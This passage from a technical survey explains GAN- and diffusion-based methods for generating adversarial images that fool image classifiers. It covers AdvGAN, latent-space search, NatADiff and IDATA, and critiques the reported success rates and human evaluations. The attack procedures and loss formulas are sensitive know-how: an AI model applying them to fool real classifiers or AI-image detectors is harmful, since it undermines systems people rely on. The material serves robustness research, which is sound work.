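where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and the terms are:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x+G(x),t)$, the target model's loss for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. It falls as the model becomes more confident in that label.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log(1-D(x+G(x)))$, the usual GAN quantity, with originals as the real images and attack images as the fakes. It falls as the two become harder to tell apart.
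- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c)$, a penalty on size. It is zero while the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation is below $c$ and grows beyond that.

In their tests, Xiao and colleagues also capped how much any single pixel value could change. With a cap of 0.3 on MNIST digits, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% of the time without the discriminator term.

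The attacker needs the target's parameters only while training the generator. Not counting its training time, AdvGAN produced 1,000 attack images in under 0.01 seconds, while an attack that optimised each image separately took over three hours.

For black-box attacks, Xiao and colleagues trained a substitute model on the target's outputs. Against one CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded 10.3% of the time when the substitute was trained only on ordinary images, and 78.5% of the time when they kept updating it with the target's outputs on the latest attack images. AdvGAN did much worse against adversarial training. Against three models that classify digits and were trained on multi-step attacks, it succeeded between 5.6% and 12.6% of the time, using images made against undefended versions of the same models.

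Xiao and colleagues tested realism on 100 larger photographs compatible with ImageNet. They picked a random wrong label for each photograph and limited the change to any pixel value to 0.01, which is two to three brightness levels out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1. All 100 attack images fooled Inception v3, a widely used image network. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of an original and its attack version for two seconds and chose the more realistic image. They chose the attack image in 49.4% of 500 decisions, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

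This result shows that people who glance at the two versions cannot reliably see the change. It is weak evidence about what the GAN contributes, because the cap alone may explain it, and the workers saw no images from another attack with the same cap, such as PGD. Each pair also showed the same real scene, so the generator never had to produce a believable object. The workers did not label the images either, but the original labels are probably still correct because the change is so small.

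### Searching near a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted changes that a person could interpret, such as a thicker pen stroke in place of noise. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled images, and then a separate network, the inverter $I$, which estimates the latent vector that would reproduce a given image. The attack looks for the nearest latent vector that changes the target's answer:

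$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

The search needs no gradients from the target. It draws thousands of latent vectors close to $I(x)$, generates an image from each and queries the target with it. If none of the images changes the target's answer, it widens the search slightly and tries again. Another version, which starts with a wide search and narrows it, took about a quarter of the time.

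The method needs only a classifier's predictions, so it also works on a random forest, which is built from decision trees and has no gradient to follow. Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest that classified digits with 90.5% accuracy and LeNet, an early neural network that did so with 98.7% accuracy. LeNet, the more accurate model, took larger changes to fool, with an average latent distance of 1.61 compared with 1.24 for the random forest.

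They also ran a small pilot study, with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants said 88% of the images made to attack the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to attack LeNet. When participants compared attacks on LeNet, they found the latent-space changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time.

The formula requires the target classifier's label to change, but the new label need not be wrong. In photographs of churches, the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower, until the classifier labeled the images "tower". A person might label them the same way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small latent change preserves the class, and that larger changes sometimes produced images that seemed to belong to another class.

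### Searching from a random start

Song and colleagues dispensed with the original image. They trained an AC-GAN, chose a source label that people should see and a target label that the model should give, and drew a random latent vector $z^0$. Gradient descent then adjusted $z$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})),$$

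$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log c(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})).$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $f(y\mid x)$ the target model's confidence in label $y$ for image $x$, $c(y\mid x)$ the auxiliary classifier's, and $m$ the length of the latent vector. If the goal is a 3 that the target classifies as an 8, $\mathcal{L}_0$ rewards the target's confidence in "8" and $\mathcal{L}_2$ rewards the auxiliary classifier's confidence in "3". $\mathcal{L}_1$ penalises any latent number that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. Without $\mathcal{L}_1$, every search for a given class might end at the same image. In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues also added a small amount of optimised noise to the generated image.

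The generated images have no original to copy a label from, so online workers voted on the label for each one. Song and colleagues first attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that small changes cannot alter most answers. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs limited any attack to at most 35.0% of images on one classifier and 5.8% on the other. Latent search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. The proofs still hold, because they cover only images close to a genuine original.

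These success rates are not the share of searches that worked. Every image shown to the workers had already fooled the target, and the rate is the share that kept the intended label. The same applies to the attacks on adversarially trained models, which aimed for a particular wrong answer:

| Images | PGD within a small bound | Latent search | Latent search with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
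| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (faces, classified by gender) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows how well these models resist bounded attacks, but it is not a direct comparison because PGD was allowed to cause any wrong answer and had to stay close to an original input.

Song and colleagues tested realism separately by pairing each generated digit with a random genuine one and asking workers to pick out the synthetic image. The workers were right 76.8% of the time for images made to attack one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other. PGD needed far larger changes than usual to reach similar success rates, and workers recognised those images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The GAN images were more realistic than PGD's heavily altered digits, but most did not pass as genuine.

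The images transferred only moderately to other classifiers. Those made without added noise to attack an adversarially trained digit network fooled the more vulnerable of the two certified classifiers 22.9% of the time. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly.

### Finer control with StyleGAN

An AC-GAN's latent vector gives an attacker little control over what changes in the picture. StyleGAN, a later and much more capable generator, separates coarse features from fine ones. Its style values control features such as the camera's viewpoint, the furniture in a room or the colours, depending on which layer they enter. Its noise values control small random details.

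Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, applied the sign rule of the fast gradient method to these values instead of to pixels. With style values $s$, noise values $n$, step length $\alpha$ and a wrong label $T$, each step is

$$s^{t+1}=s^{t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(f(g(s^{t},n)),T)\big),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss. The update for $n$ has the same form. The attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. For photographs of rooms, buildings, cars and cats from the LSUN collection, this took an average of 3.7 steps when only the noise changed and 6.8 when only the style changed. To attack a real photograph, Poursaeed and colleagues first searched for style and noise values that reproduced it closely.

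Three workers labelled each of 4,800 attack images, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. A few style changes left the picture unrecognisable. In a separate test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.7% of ordinary StyleGAN images real, so about a quarter failed the test even without an attack. The share was 74.3% for noise-based images and 70.8% for style-based ones, a drop of at most four percentage points.

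The workers saw only LSUN images, but Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Some of those attacks removed a man's beard or made a woman's face look more masculine. High label agreement on bedrooms and cars does not show that people would keep the original label for these faces.

### Retraining the generator

Latent search has to start again for each image. An attacker can instead change the generator's parameters, so that almost any latent vector produces an adversarial example.

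Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, added the target model's loss to ordinary GAN training. Some of the resulting images fit their labels poorly because they looked like a mix of the intended digit and the wrong answer. For example, 1s and 7s that the model was supposed to classify as "2" developed spots at their ends that made them look more like 2s. Tsai reduced this problem by ignoring the target model's loss for any image that already fooled it.

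In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured the conflict behind such problems. At each training step, they compared the direction that would make the images more realistic with the one that would make them fool the target. When training began from scratch, the two directions became almost exactly opposite. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict, so they trained an ordinary GAN first and then introduced the attack.

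For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, their attack loss is the target's score for the intended label minus its highest score for another label. It is negative once the target is wrong. They combined it with the ordinary GAN loss as

$$s(\ell_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{attack}}),\qquad s(\ell)=\begin{cases}1+e^{\ell}&\ell\le 0\\ 2+\ell&\ell>0.\end{cases}$$

As a loss falls below zero, $s$ levels off towards 1, so the generator gains little from making a wrong answer more confident and more from improving the picture. The attack still tended to dominate, so Dunn and colleagues used the combined loss at only about one in ten steps on MNIST and the ordinary GAN loss at the rest.

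In the first of two crowd tests, workers classified generated digits that had fooled a certified classifier, and on average they gave 80% of them the intended label. Before retraining, the same GAN also produced some images that the classifier got wrong, but workers gave only 66% of those the intended label. In the second test, workers had to find one generated digit among nine genuine ones. They failed about 50% of the time, whereas they would have failed 90% of the time if the generated images had been perfectly realistic. An image can therefore be clearly readable as a 4 and still look generated. The failure rate before retraining was 53%, so most of the lost realism came from the GAN itself rather than the retraining.

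Dunn and colleagues also claim that their retrained generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song and colleagues' search. They get this figure by counting passes through networks rather than measuring time. The search takes 100 to 500 iterations per image. Each iteration makes four passes, forward and backward through both the generator and the classifier, so the search makes 400 to 2,000 passes per image, compared with one for a retrained generator.

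The count excludes the retraining, which for one MNIST attack took 45,000 steps on batches of 100 images. If processing one image in a training step takes about as much computation as one search iteration, retraining saves computation overall only after the attacker generates roughly 9,000 to 45,000 attack images. Some generated images also fail to fool the target, so the attacker has to filter them out.

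The method scaled to ImageNet photographs, but the images got worse. Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN, a large published generator, and within 40 steps more than 99% of its images fooled the target. Making the target give one chosen wrong label was harder, and it took around 100 steps before more than 10% of the images succeeded. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to about 12, which matched the best GANs of mid-2017.

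*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) preserves realism differently. It copies a trained generator and retrains the copy to fool the target, penalizing the distance between the copy's image and the one the original generator makes from the same latent vector and label. Its attacks succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time against four digit models adversarially trained with multi-step attacks. Excluding training time, it made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for latent search.

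Dunn and colleagues object that AT-GAN's success rates assume every image keeps its intended label. The 80% result in their own label test suggests how much that assumption could matter. They also argue that the penalty pulls the attack's images toward the original generator's but doesn't guarantee that each is within a fixed distance of a realistic image.

### Limits of GAN-based attacks

If a generator draws hands badly or blurs wheels, its attack images will have the same flaws. Zhao and colleagues and Tsai both say the quality of the GAN limits their results. GANs are also hard to train. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of the generator, the discriminator and the inverter carefully to stop training from collapsing.

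Even a good generator is reliable only for latent vectors like those used in training. Suppose a latent vector has 128 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its length is then close to $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$ and almost always between 9 and 14. Doubling every number gives a length of about 22.6, which almost never occurs in training. Because the discriminator has not evaluated images made from such vectors, training has not corrected their artefacts, such as smeared textures or broken outlines. Song and colleagues' $\mathcal{L}_1$ term reduces this risk by keeping the search near an ordinary random vector, but it also restricts the attack.

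The generator may produce an image that doesn't match the label it was given. In Song and colleagues' test, people often disagreed with the label for images meant to be 1s. The auxiliary classifier is supposed to prevent such failures, but it may make the same mistakes as the target model.

Attacks on real photographs also depend on how well the generator can reproduce them. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists three weaknesses of an earlier query attack built on StyleGAN2. The latent space has too few dimensions for an efficient search, the reconstructed photograph differs from the original before the attack begins, and a generator trained on faces does not work for other subjects.

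### GANs in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use GANs for experiments on small images, where trained generators are freely available and need little compute. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched the latent spaces of conditional GANs without gradients. Their program starts with a population of random latent vectors, generates an image from each, and scores it by the target classifier's response. It then combines and mutates the best vectors over 400 generations. With the better of two scoring rules, 35% of all the digits and 75% of all the CIFAR-10 images generated during the search fooled the target.

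That scoring rule rewards a low probability for the intended label and a near tie between the target's top two labels. A digit that looks half like a 3 and half like a 9 would also score well. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the images correctly, but they describe no test with human judges.

Later attacks have kept AdvGAN's idea of training a network once and reusing it more often than they have kept the GAN. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, treats trained perturbation generators as a separate family of transfer attacks. Several of them train the generator to disrupt the features another network extracts from the image, without training it against a discriminator. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a reusable attack against programs that detect AI-generated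 pictures. In one test, the attack was trained on pictures from all but one image generator, and it often still reduced detection of pictures from the one left out.

Newer attacks also search the latent spaces of other generative models. *Latent Magic* (2023) called the latent spaces of earlier GAN attacks coarse and their results less effective than changes to pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. An encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller set of numbers, the attack adjusts those numbers to fool a substitute classifier, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. Unlike a GAN trained on faces or digits, this autoencoder can handle photographs of almost any subject.

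## How do diffusion models generate adversarial inputs?

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over dozens or hundreds of steps, whereas a GAN turns a latent vector into an image in a single pass. At each step, an attacker can push the image slightly towards misclassification, and the remaining steps tend to make it look natural again. Diffusion models also produce better photographic images of varied subjects than GANs, which makes them useful for attacking ImageNet classifiers.

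### Adding and removing noise

Training starts with a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ contains one random number, from a standard normal distribution, for each pixel value. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, $T$, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

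$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.8, its noise is 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The noisy value is $0.8\times0.8+0.6\times0.5=0.94$. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the estimated true value is $(0.94-0.6\times0.4)/0.8=0.875$.

An estimate made from heavy noise is rough, so the model works towards the final image in stages:

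1. Start with pure noise.
2. Predict the noise in the current image and estimate the clean image.
3. Mix the estimate with slightly less noise than before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The predicted noise also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image. It shows how to change each pixel to make the image more probable:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)=-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

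In the example, the score is $-0.4/0.6\approx-0.67$, so lowering the pixel's value would make the image more probable. Stable Diffusion applies the same procedure to an autoencoder's latent vector instead of to pixels, then decodes the result.

### Guidance towards a label

To generate a picture of a particular thing, the model needs the score for images with label $y$. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

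$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The first part makes the image look natural. The second makes it look more like $y$ and can come from a classifier, a method called classifier guidance. Giving the second part a larger weight makes the images match the label more closely but reduces their variety. The classifier has to classify partly denoised images, so its developers train it on noisy ones.

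Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier. One network predicts the noise both with the label and without it, and sampling exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\omega\,v_y,\qquad v_y=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The weight $\omega$ is often well above 1, and $y$ can be a text prompt.

### Adding the target model's gradient

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, combined the two kinds of guidance. Classifier-free guidance steers the picture towards the true label, such as "mushroom", while the target model's gradient pushes it towards a wrong label $y_a$. After each ordinary denoising step, the attack adds a correction to the resulting image $x'$:

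$$x'\;\leftarrow\;x'+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x'}\log p_f(y_a\mid x').$$

Here $p_f$ is the target's probability for the wrong label, $s$ is the strength of the attack and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the random part of the step. The factor $\sigma_t^2$ follows from Bayes' rule. If the next image has a normal distribution and $\log p_f$ is roughly linear nearby, conditioning on the wrong label shifts the mean by $\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient of $\log p_f$.

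After generating an image, the attack also uses the target's gradient on that image to adjust the starting noise, then samples again. Dai and colleagues did this for five rounds on ImageNet and ten on handwritten digits. The attack uses an existing diffusion model without training it, but requires access to the target's gradients.

AdvDiffuser, published by Xinquan Chen and colleagues in 2023, also alters the image at every sampling step, but with PGD. Dai and colleagues argue that PGD's changes disturb the sampling process and make the images worse. In their tests on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time, and their reimplementation of AdvDiffuser succeeded 95.4% of the time.

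The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the features that an image network extracts from two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. The diffusion model's FID rose from 12.3 without an attack to 16.2 with AdvDiff and 26.8 with AdvDiffuser. But AdvDiff had to produce images that would be given a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success for AdvDiffuser. A version of AdvDiff for which any wrong label counted had an FID of 22.8, so much of the difference may come from the goal rather than the form of the gradient.

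The comparison with GANs also depends on the measure. Song and colleagues' latent search, run on BigGAN, and AdvDiff each raised FID by just over 30%, but the Inception Score fell by 48% for the GAN attack and only 10% for AdvDiff. The Inception Score relies on an image classifier's predictions, and as Dai and colleagues note, an attack that transfers to this classifier will lower the score.

### Editing an existing photograph

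DiffAttack and ACA, two attacks that different research groups released in 2023, start from a real photograph. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, describe the procedure that such attacks share:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent vector.
2. Run the diffusion process towards noise as far as step $\tau$, using a deterministic method so that denoising would lead back to roughly the same photograph.
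3. Add a change $\delta$ to the noisy latent vector.
4. Denoise and decode it, and give the result to a classifier.
5. Backpropagate the classifier's loss through the decoder and all the denoising steps, adjust $\delta$, and return to step 3.

AdvDiff changes an image while generating it, whereas attacks that start from an existing photograph repeatedly revise one change to it. The photograph supplies the scene and the label. Most of these attacks add only a little noise, often stopping about a tenth of the way to pure noise, which preserves the scene but limits what they can alter.

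DiffAttack also disturbs the diffusion model's cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to regions of the picture. It preserves the layout by keeping the self-attention, which relates the regions to one another, close to its original state. ACA makes larger changes to the content. In Pan and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the substitute model, the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.137 for DiffAttack and 0.378 for ACA.

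### Hidden perturbations

Collins and colleagues found that plain guidance with the target's gradient often produces an ordinary picture with a small adversarial change. When they compared images generated with and without this guidance, the difference was a faint perturbation much like PGD's. This happened even though the attack had no norm bound and, because it generates images from scratch, should be able to fool the target with an unusual object or scene.

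They suggest that this happens because the target is an ordinary classifier. A classifier built for guidance is trained on noisy images, which makes it less sensitive to faint patterns, so its gradient has to change something visible. With an ordinary classifier, the quickest way to raise the probability of "banana" is to add a tiny pattern. The diffusion model meanwhile pulls the picture towards natural images, and a normal-looking burger with an invisible pattern satisfies both the classifier and the diffusion model.

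Cropping or rotation easily disrupts small perturbations, and the guided images had the same weakness. When Collins and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5% for PGD and from 99.6% to 35.2% for plain guidance towards a random wrong label.

The experiments applied plain guidance only during the last fifth of the noise schedule, which may partly explain this result. Early denoising steps settle the main contents of a picture and later ones fill in detail, so guidance that begins late can do little to change what the picture shows.

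### Three remedies in NatADiff

NatADiff, Collins and colleagues' own method, starts guidance much earlier. It gives the classifier the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy one and makes three further changes.

The first is to average over image transforms. At each step, the method makes several altered copies of $\hat x_0$, averages the classifier's raw scores for them, and computes the gradient from this average:

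$$g=\nabla_{x_t}\log\sigma_{\tilde y}\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_i h(\mathcal T_i(\hat x_0))\Big).$$

Here $h$ gives the classifier's raw scores, each $\mathcal T_i$ is a transform, and $\sigma_{\tilde y}$ converts the average scores into a probability for the wrong label $\tilde y$. The attack rescales $g$ to length 1 before using it. A faint pattern that works on one transformed copy may fail on another, so its contribution tends to average out. A visible feature, such as the yellow curve of a banana, still contributes when the picture is cropped or rotated.

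Averaging removes many of the easy solutions but doesn't lead the image to a better one. Collins and colleagues therefore added guidance towards the overlap of the two classes. They reasoned that a classifier's everyday mistakes often involve cues from the wrong class. One real photograph, for example, shows a school bus beside snowbanks, and ResNet-50 labelled it as a snowplough. To imitate such cases, NatADiff uses a second prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger" for a tiger that the target should label as toilet paper:

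$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y}.$$

The vector $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ is the change that the joint prompt causes in the predicted noise, and $\mu$ sets its share. With the usual settings of $\omega=\rho=7.5$ and $\mu=0.2$, the "tiger" prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt has a weight of 1.5.

This steering can make the image look unnatural, so time-travel sampling gives the diffusion model more chances to repair it. After a denoising step in the middle of the process, the method adds the noise back and denoises again, five times. The whole attack takes about 103 seconds per image, compared with 13.5 seconds for plain guidance and 0.3 seconds for PGD.

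### Success, transfer and image quality

Collins and colleagues ran each attack on ResNet-50 and tested the images on eight other classifiers, including two with adversarial training. NatADiff and plain guidance targeted either a random wrong label or the wrong label closest in meaning to the true one. The table gives the average for the other eight models separately, because including ResNet-50 would hide differences in how well the attacks transfer. ImageNet-A is a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

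| Images | ResNet-50 wrong | Other eight models wrong, on average | FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported | not reported |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Plain guidance, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
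| Plain guidance, similar label | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff transfers much better than plain guidance. Averaged over all nine models, it succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% for plain guidance towards a random label. The overlap guidance accounts for only part of this gain, since NatADiff still reached 52.1% with $\mu$ set to zero.

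Some of the transfer may have little to do with the attack. Collins and colleagues give no error rate for ordinary Stable Diffusion images, and classifiers may get many of those wrong too. In a test with 50 images and weak guidance, ResNet-50 misclassified 38% of the images made to attack it, while the other models misclassified 26% to 38%. If ResNet-50's gradient had caused most of the errors, ResNet-50 should have done noticeably worse than the other models.

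The FID results only partly support the claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural mistakes. With random labels, NatADiff's images are closer to ImageNet-A than plainly guided images are, but with similar labels they are further away. DiffAttack and ACA do about as well as NatADiff with random labels. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the photographs those attacks start from, but they report an FID of 94.7 for the unaltered photographs, which doesn't fit that explanation.

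### Does the true label survive?

Adding features of the wrong class to an image could easily make the wrong label correct. If an image of a tiger were changed into an image of a roll of toilet paper, it would count as a successful attack and would appear to transfer to every good classifier.

When Collins and colleagues raised $\mu$, some pictures contained both objects, and in others the wrong object completely replaced the right one. Between $\mu=0$ and $\mu=0.5$, the automatic measures improved, with average success rising from 52.1% to 69.5% and FID to ordinary photographs falling from 67.7 to 61.7. They chose $\mu=0.2$ after inspecting images by eye.

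Each of 22 people then viewed 60 images made at this setting, using 148 classes that are easy to recognise. Participants chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. If the same 9% failure rate applied to all the random-label images, and every failure had counted as a transfer success, the true transfer rate would still be about 43%. But the questions did not offer "both" as an answer, so the 91% may include images where the target's label was also defensible.

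An attack's success rate can also be high because its images are flawed. When Collins and colleagues used NatADiff with random labels against ViT-H, a much larger classifier, many images had obvious artefacts. Average success across the nine models was 73.2%, the highest in the main experiments, but FID to ordinary photographs rose to 88.0. Collins and colleagues say the artefacts inflated the success rate.

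### Holding the label fixed

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to control the label directly in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*. They wanted to use images that a classifier gets wrong as extra training data, and a mislabelled image would train the classifier on a wrong answer. Their method, RiskyDiff, relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a matching description have similar embeddings.

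RiskyDiff uses a diffusion model that accepts both a text embedding and an image embedding. It works as follows:

1. Take real images of the class, compute the mean and variance of their embeddings, and draw new embeddings from a normal distribution with these values.
2. Keep an embedding only if a small network, trained on the target's past mistakes, predicts that the target will fail on it.
3. Generate an image from this embedding and the name of the class, guiding each step to increase the score

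$$\hat S=\ell(f(\hat x),y)+\lambda\,h(\hat x)\cdot y_{\text{text}} .$$

The first term is the target's loss on the estimated clean image $\hat x$, so it rises as the target becomes less likely to give the true label $y$. The second contains the conformity score, $h(\hat x)\cdot y_{\text{text}}$, which is the dot product of the CLIP embeddings of the image and the class name. This score rises as the image matches the name more closely. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

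On ImageNet, ResNet-50 misclassified 71.5% of RiskyDiff's images, compared with 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff. Three other ImageNet classifiers misclassified 39.0% to 42.6% of RiskyDiff's images. The attack transferred much less well between classifiers on NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in different surroundings, with success rates of 6.4% to 12.7%.

The 12.5% for AdvDiff is far below the 99.8% that Dai and colleagues reported. Yu and colleagues used the released code and its own settings, and they do not explain the gap. Collins and colleagues' version of plain guidance reached 99.6%, but it made up to five attempts per image and increased the guidance after each failure. Guidance strength greatly affects these attacks. RiskyDiff's error rate on NICO++ ranged from 8.6% to 73.8% as Yu and colleagues raised the guidance scale from 1 to 50, and above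 20 many more pictures stopped looking like their class.

The conformity score has a similar trade-off. On NICO++, the error rate was 41.3% with $\lambda$ set to zero, 40.2% at the chosen value of 0.0001, and 15.9% at 0.1. The chosen value therefore barely reduces the attack's effectiveness, but it is also a weak constraint.

Yu and colleagues checked the labels by looking at examples, some of which showed that the other methods' "cats" had turned into something closer to tigers. They did not ask independent people to label the images. As indirect evidence, they added the images to the training data, retrained the classifiers and measured accuracy on ordinary pictures. PACS, one of the test collections, contains paintings, photographs, cartoons and sketches. The classifiers trained on paintings and then had to recognise the other styles. The results for ResNet-50 were:

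| Images added to the training data | CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | PACS, new styles | NICO++, new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Same diffusion model, no attack | 79.4% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| AdvDiffuser | 78.8% | 74.2% | 69.4% |
| AdvDiff | 78.4% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| RiskyDiff | 79.7% | 81.4% | 71.5% |

Retraining on RiskyDiff's images improved accuracy in every case, so most of their labels are probably usable. On CIFAR-100, though, images generated without any attack gave most of the same improvement. Yu and colleagues interpret the weaker results of AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff as a sign of wrong labels. But on PACS, ordinary generated images, which should mostly match their labels, lowered accuracy by just as much, so retraining accuracy evidently depends on more than whether the labels are right.

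### Attacks from 2026

Editing attacks use a lot of memory because backpropagation has to store the result of every denoising step. IDATA, Pan and colleagues' own attack, avoids this with steps that it can run exactly in reverse. It keeps two copies of the latent vector, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and uses each to update the other:

$$u^x=a\,z^x+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y),\qquad u^y=a\,z^y+b\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x).$$

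Given $u^x$ and $u^y$, the program can compute $\epsilon_\theta(u^x)$ and solve the second equation for $z^y$. It can then compute $\epsilon_\theta(z^y)$ and solve the first for $z^x$. Because it recalculates earlier results instead of storing them, memory use does not grow with the number of steps. IDATA can therefore start its edit at step 20 of 50, much further towards noise than the usual tenth.

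IDATA also splits the latent vector into low frequencies, which hold broad shapes, and high frequencies, which hold fine detail. It changes only the low frequencies. A penalty on LPIPS keeps the result close to the original photograph.

With ResNet-50 as the substitute, IDATA's images fooled ten other models 62.7% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack and 60.5% for ACA. Across four substitutes, IDATA beat the best competing method by about 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Memory use improved much more, with the peak falling from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and no drop in how often the images fooled other models.

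In Pan and colleagues' comparison, restricting the reversible attack to low frequencies made the changes less visible, improving LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, but reduced average success from 67.3% to 65.0%. This small drop in transfer is evidence against their argument that low-frequency changes transfer better because different models rely on the same broad shapes.

*Latent Transfer Attack* edits the latent vector $z$ of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder directly, without any denoising. Over 150 steps, it adjusts $z$ to minimise

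$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max\big(0,\,|x_{\text{adv},i}-x_i|-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first term rewards a high loss on the substitute classifier $f$, averaged over random resizings and crops $t$ of the decoded picture $\mathrm{Dec}(z)$. The second penalises, but does not prevent, changes of more than $\varepsilon$ in any pixel value, where $\varepsilon$ is 16 brightness levels out of 255. Every ten steps, the attack smooths the change to the latent vector to remove artefacts.

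With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the images fooled eight other models 88.7% of the time on average. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which alters pixels, reached 82.2%, and DiffAttack reached 45.9%. Transfer rates are hard to compare across papers. For example, DiffAttack images made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 47% of the time in both this test and the one by Collins and colleagues, but 69% of the time in the one by Pan and colleagues.

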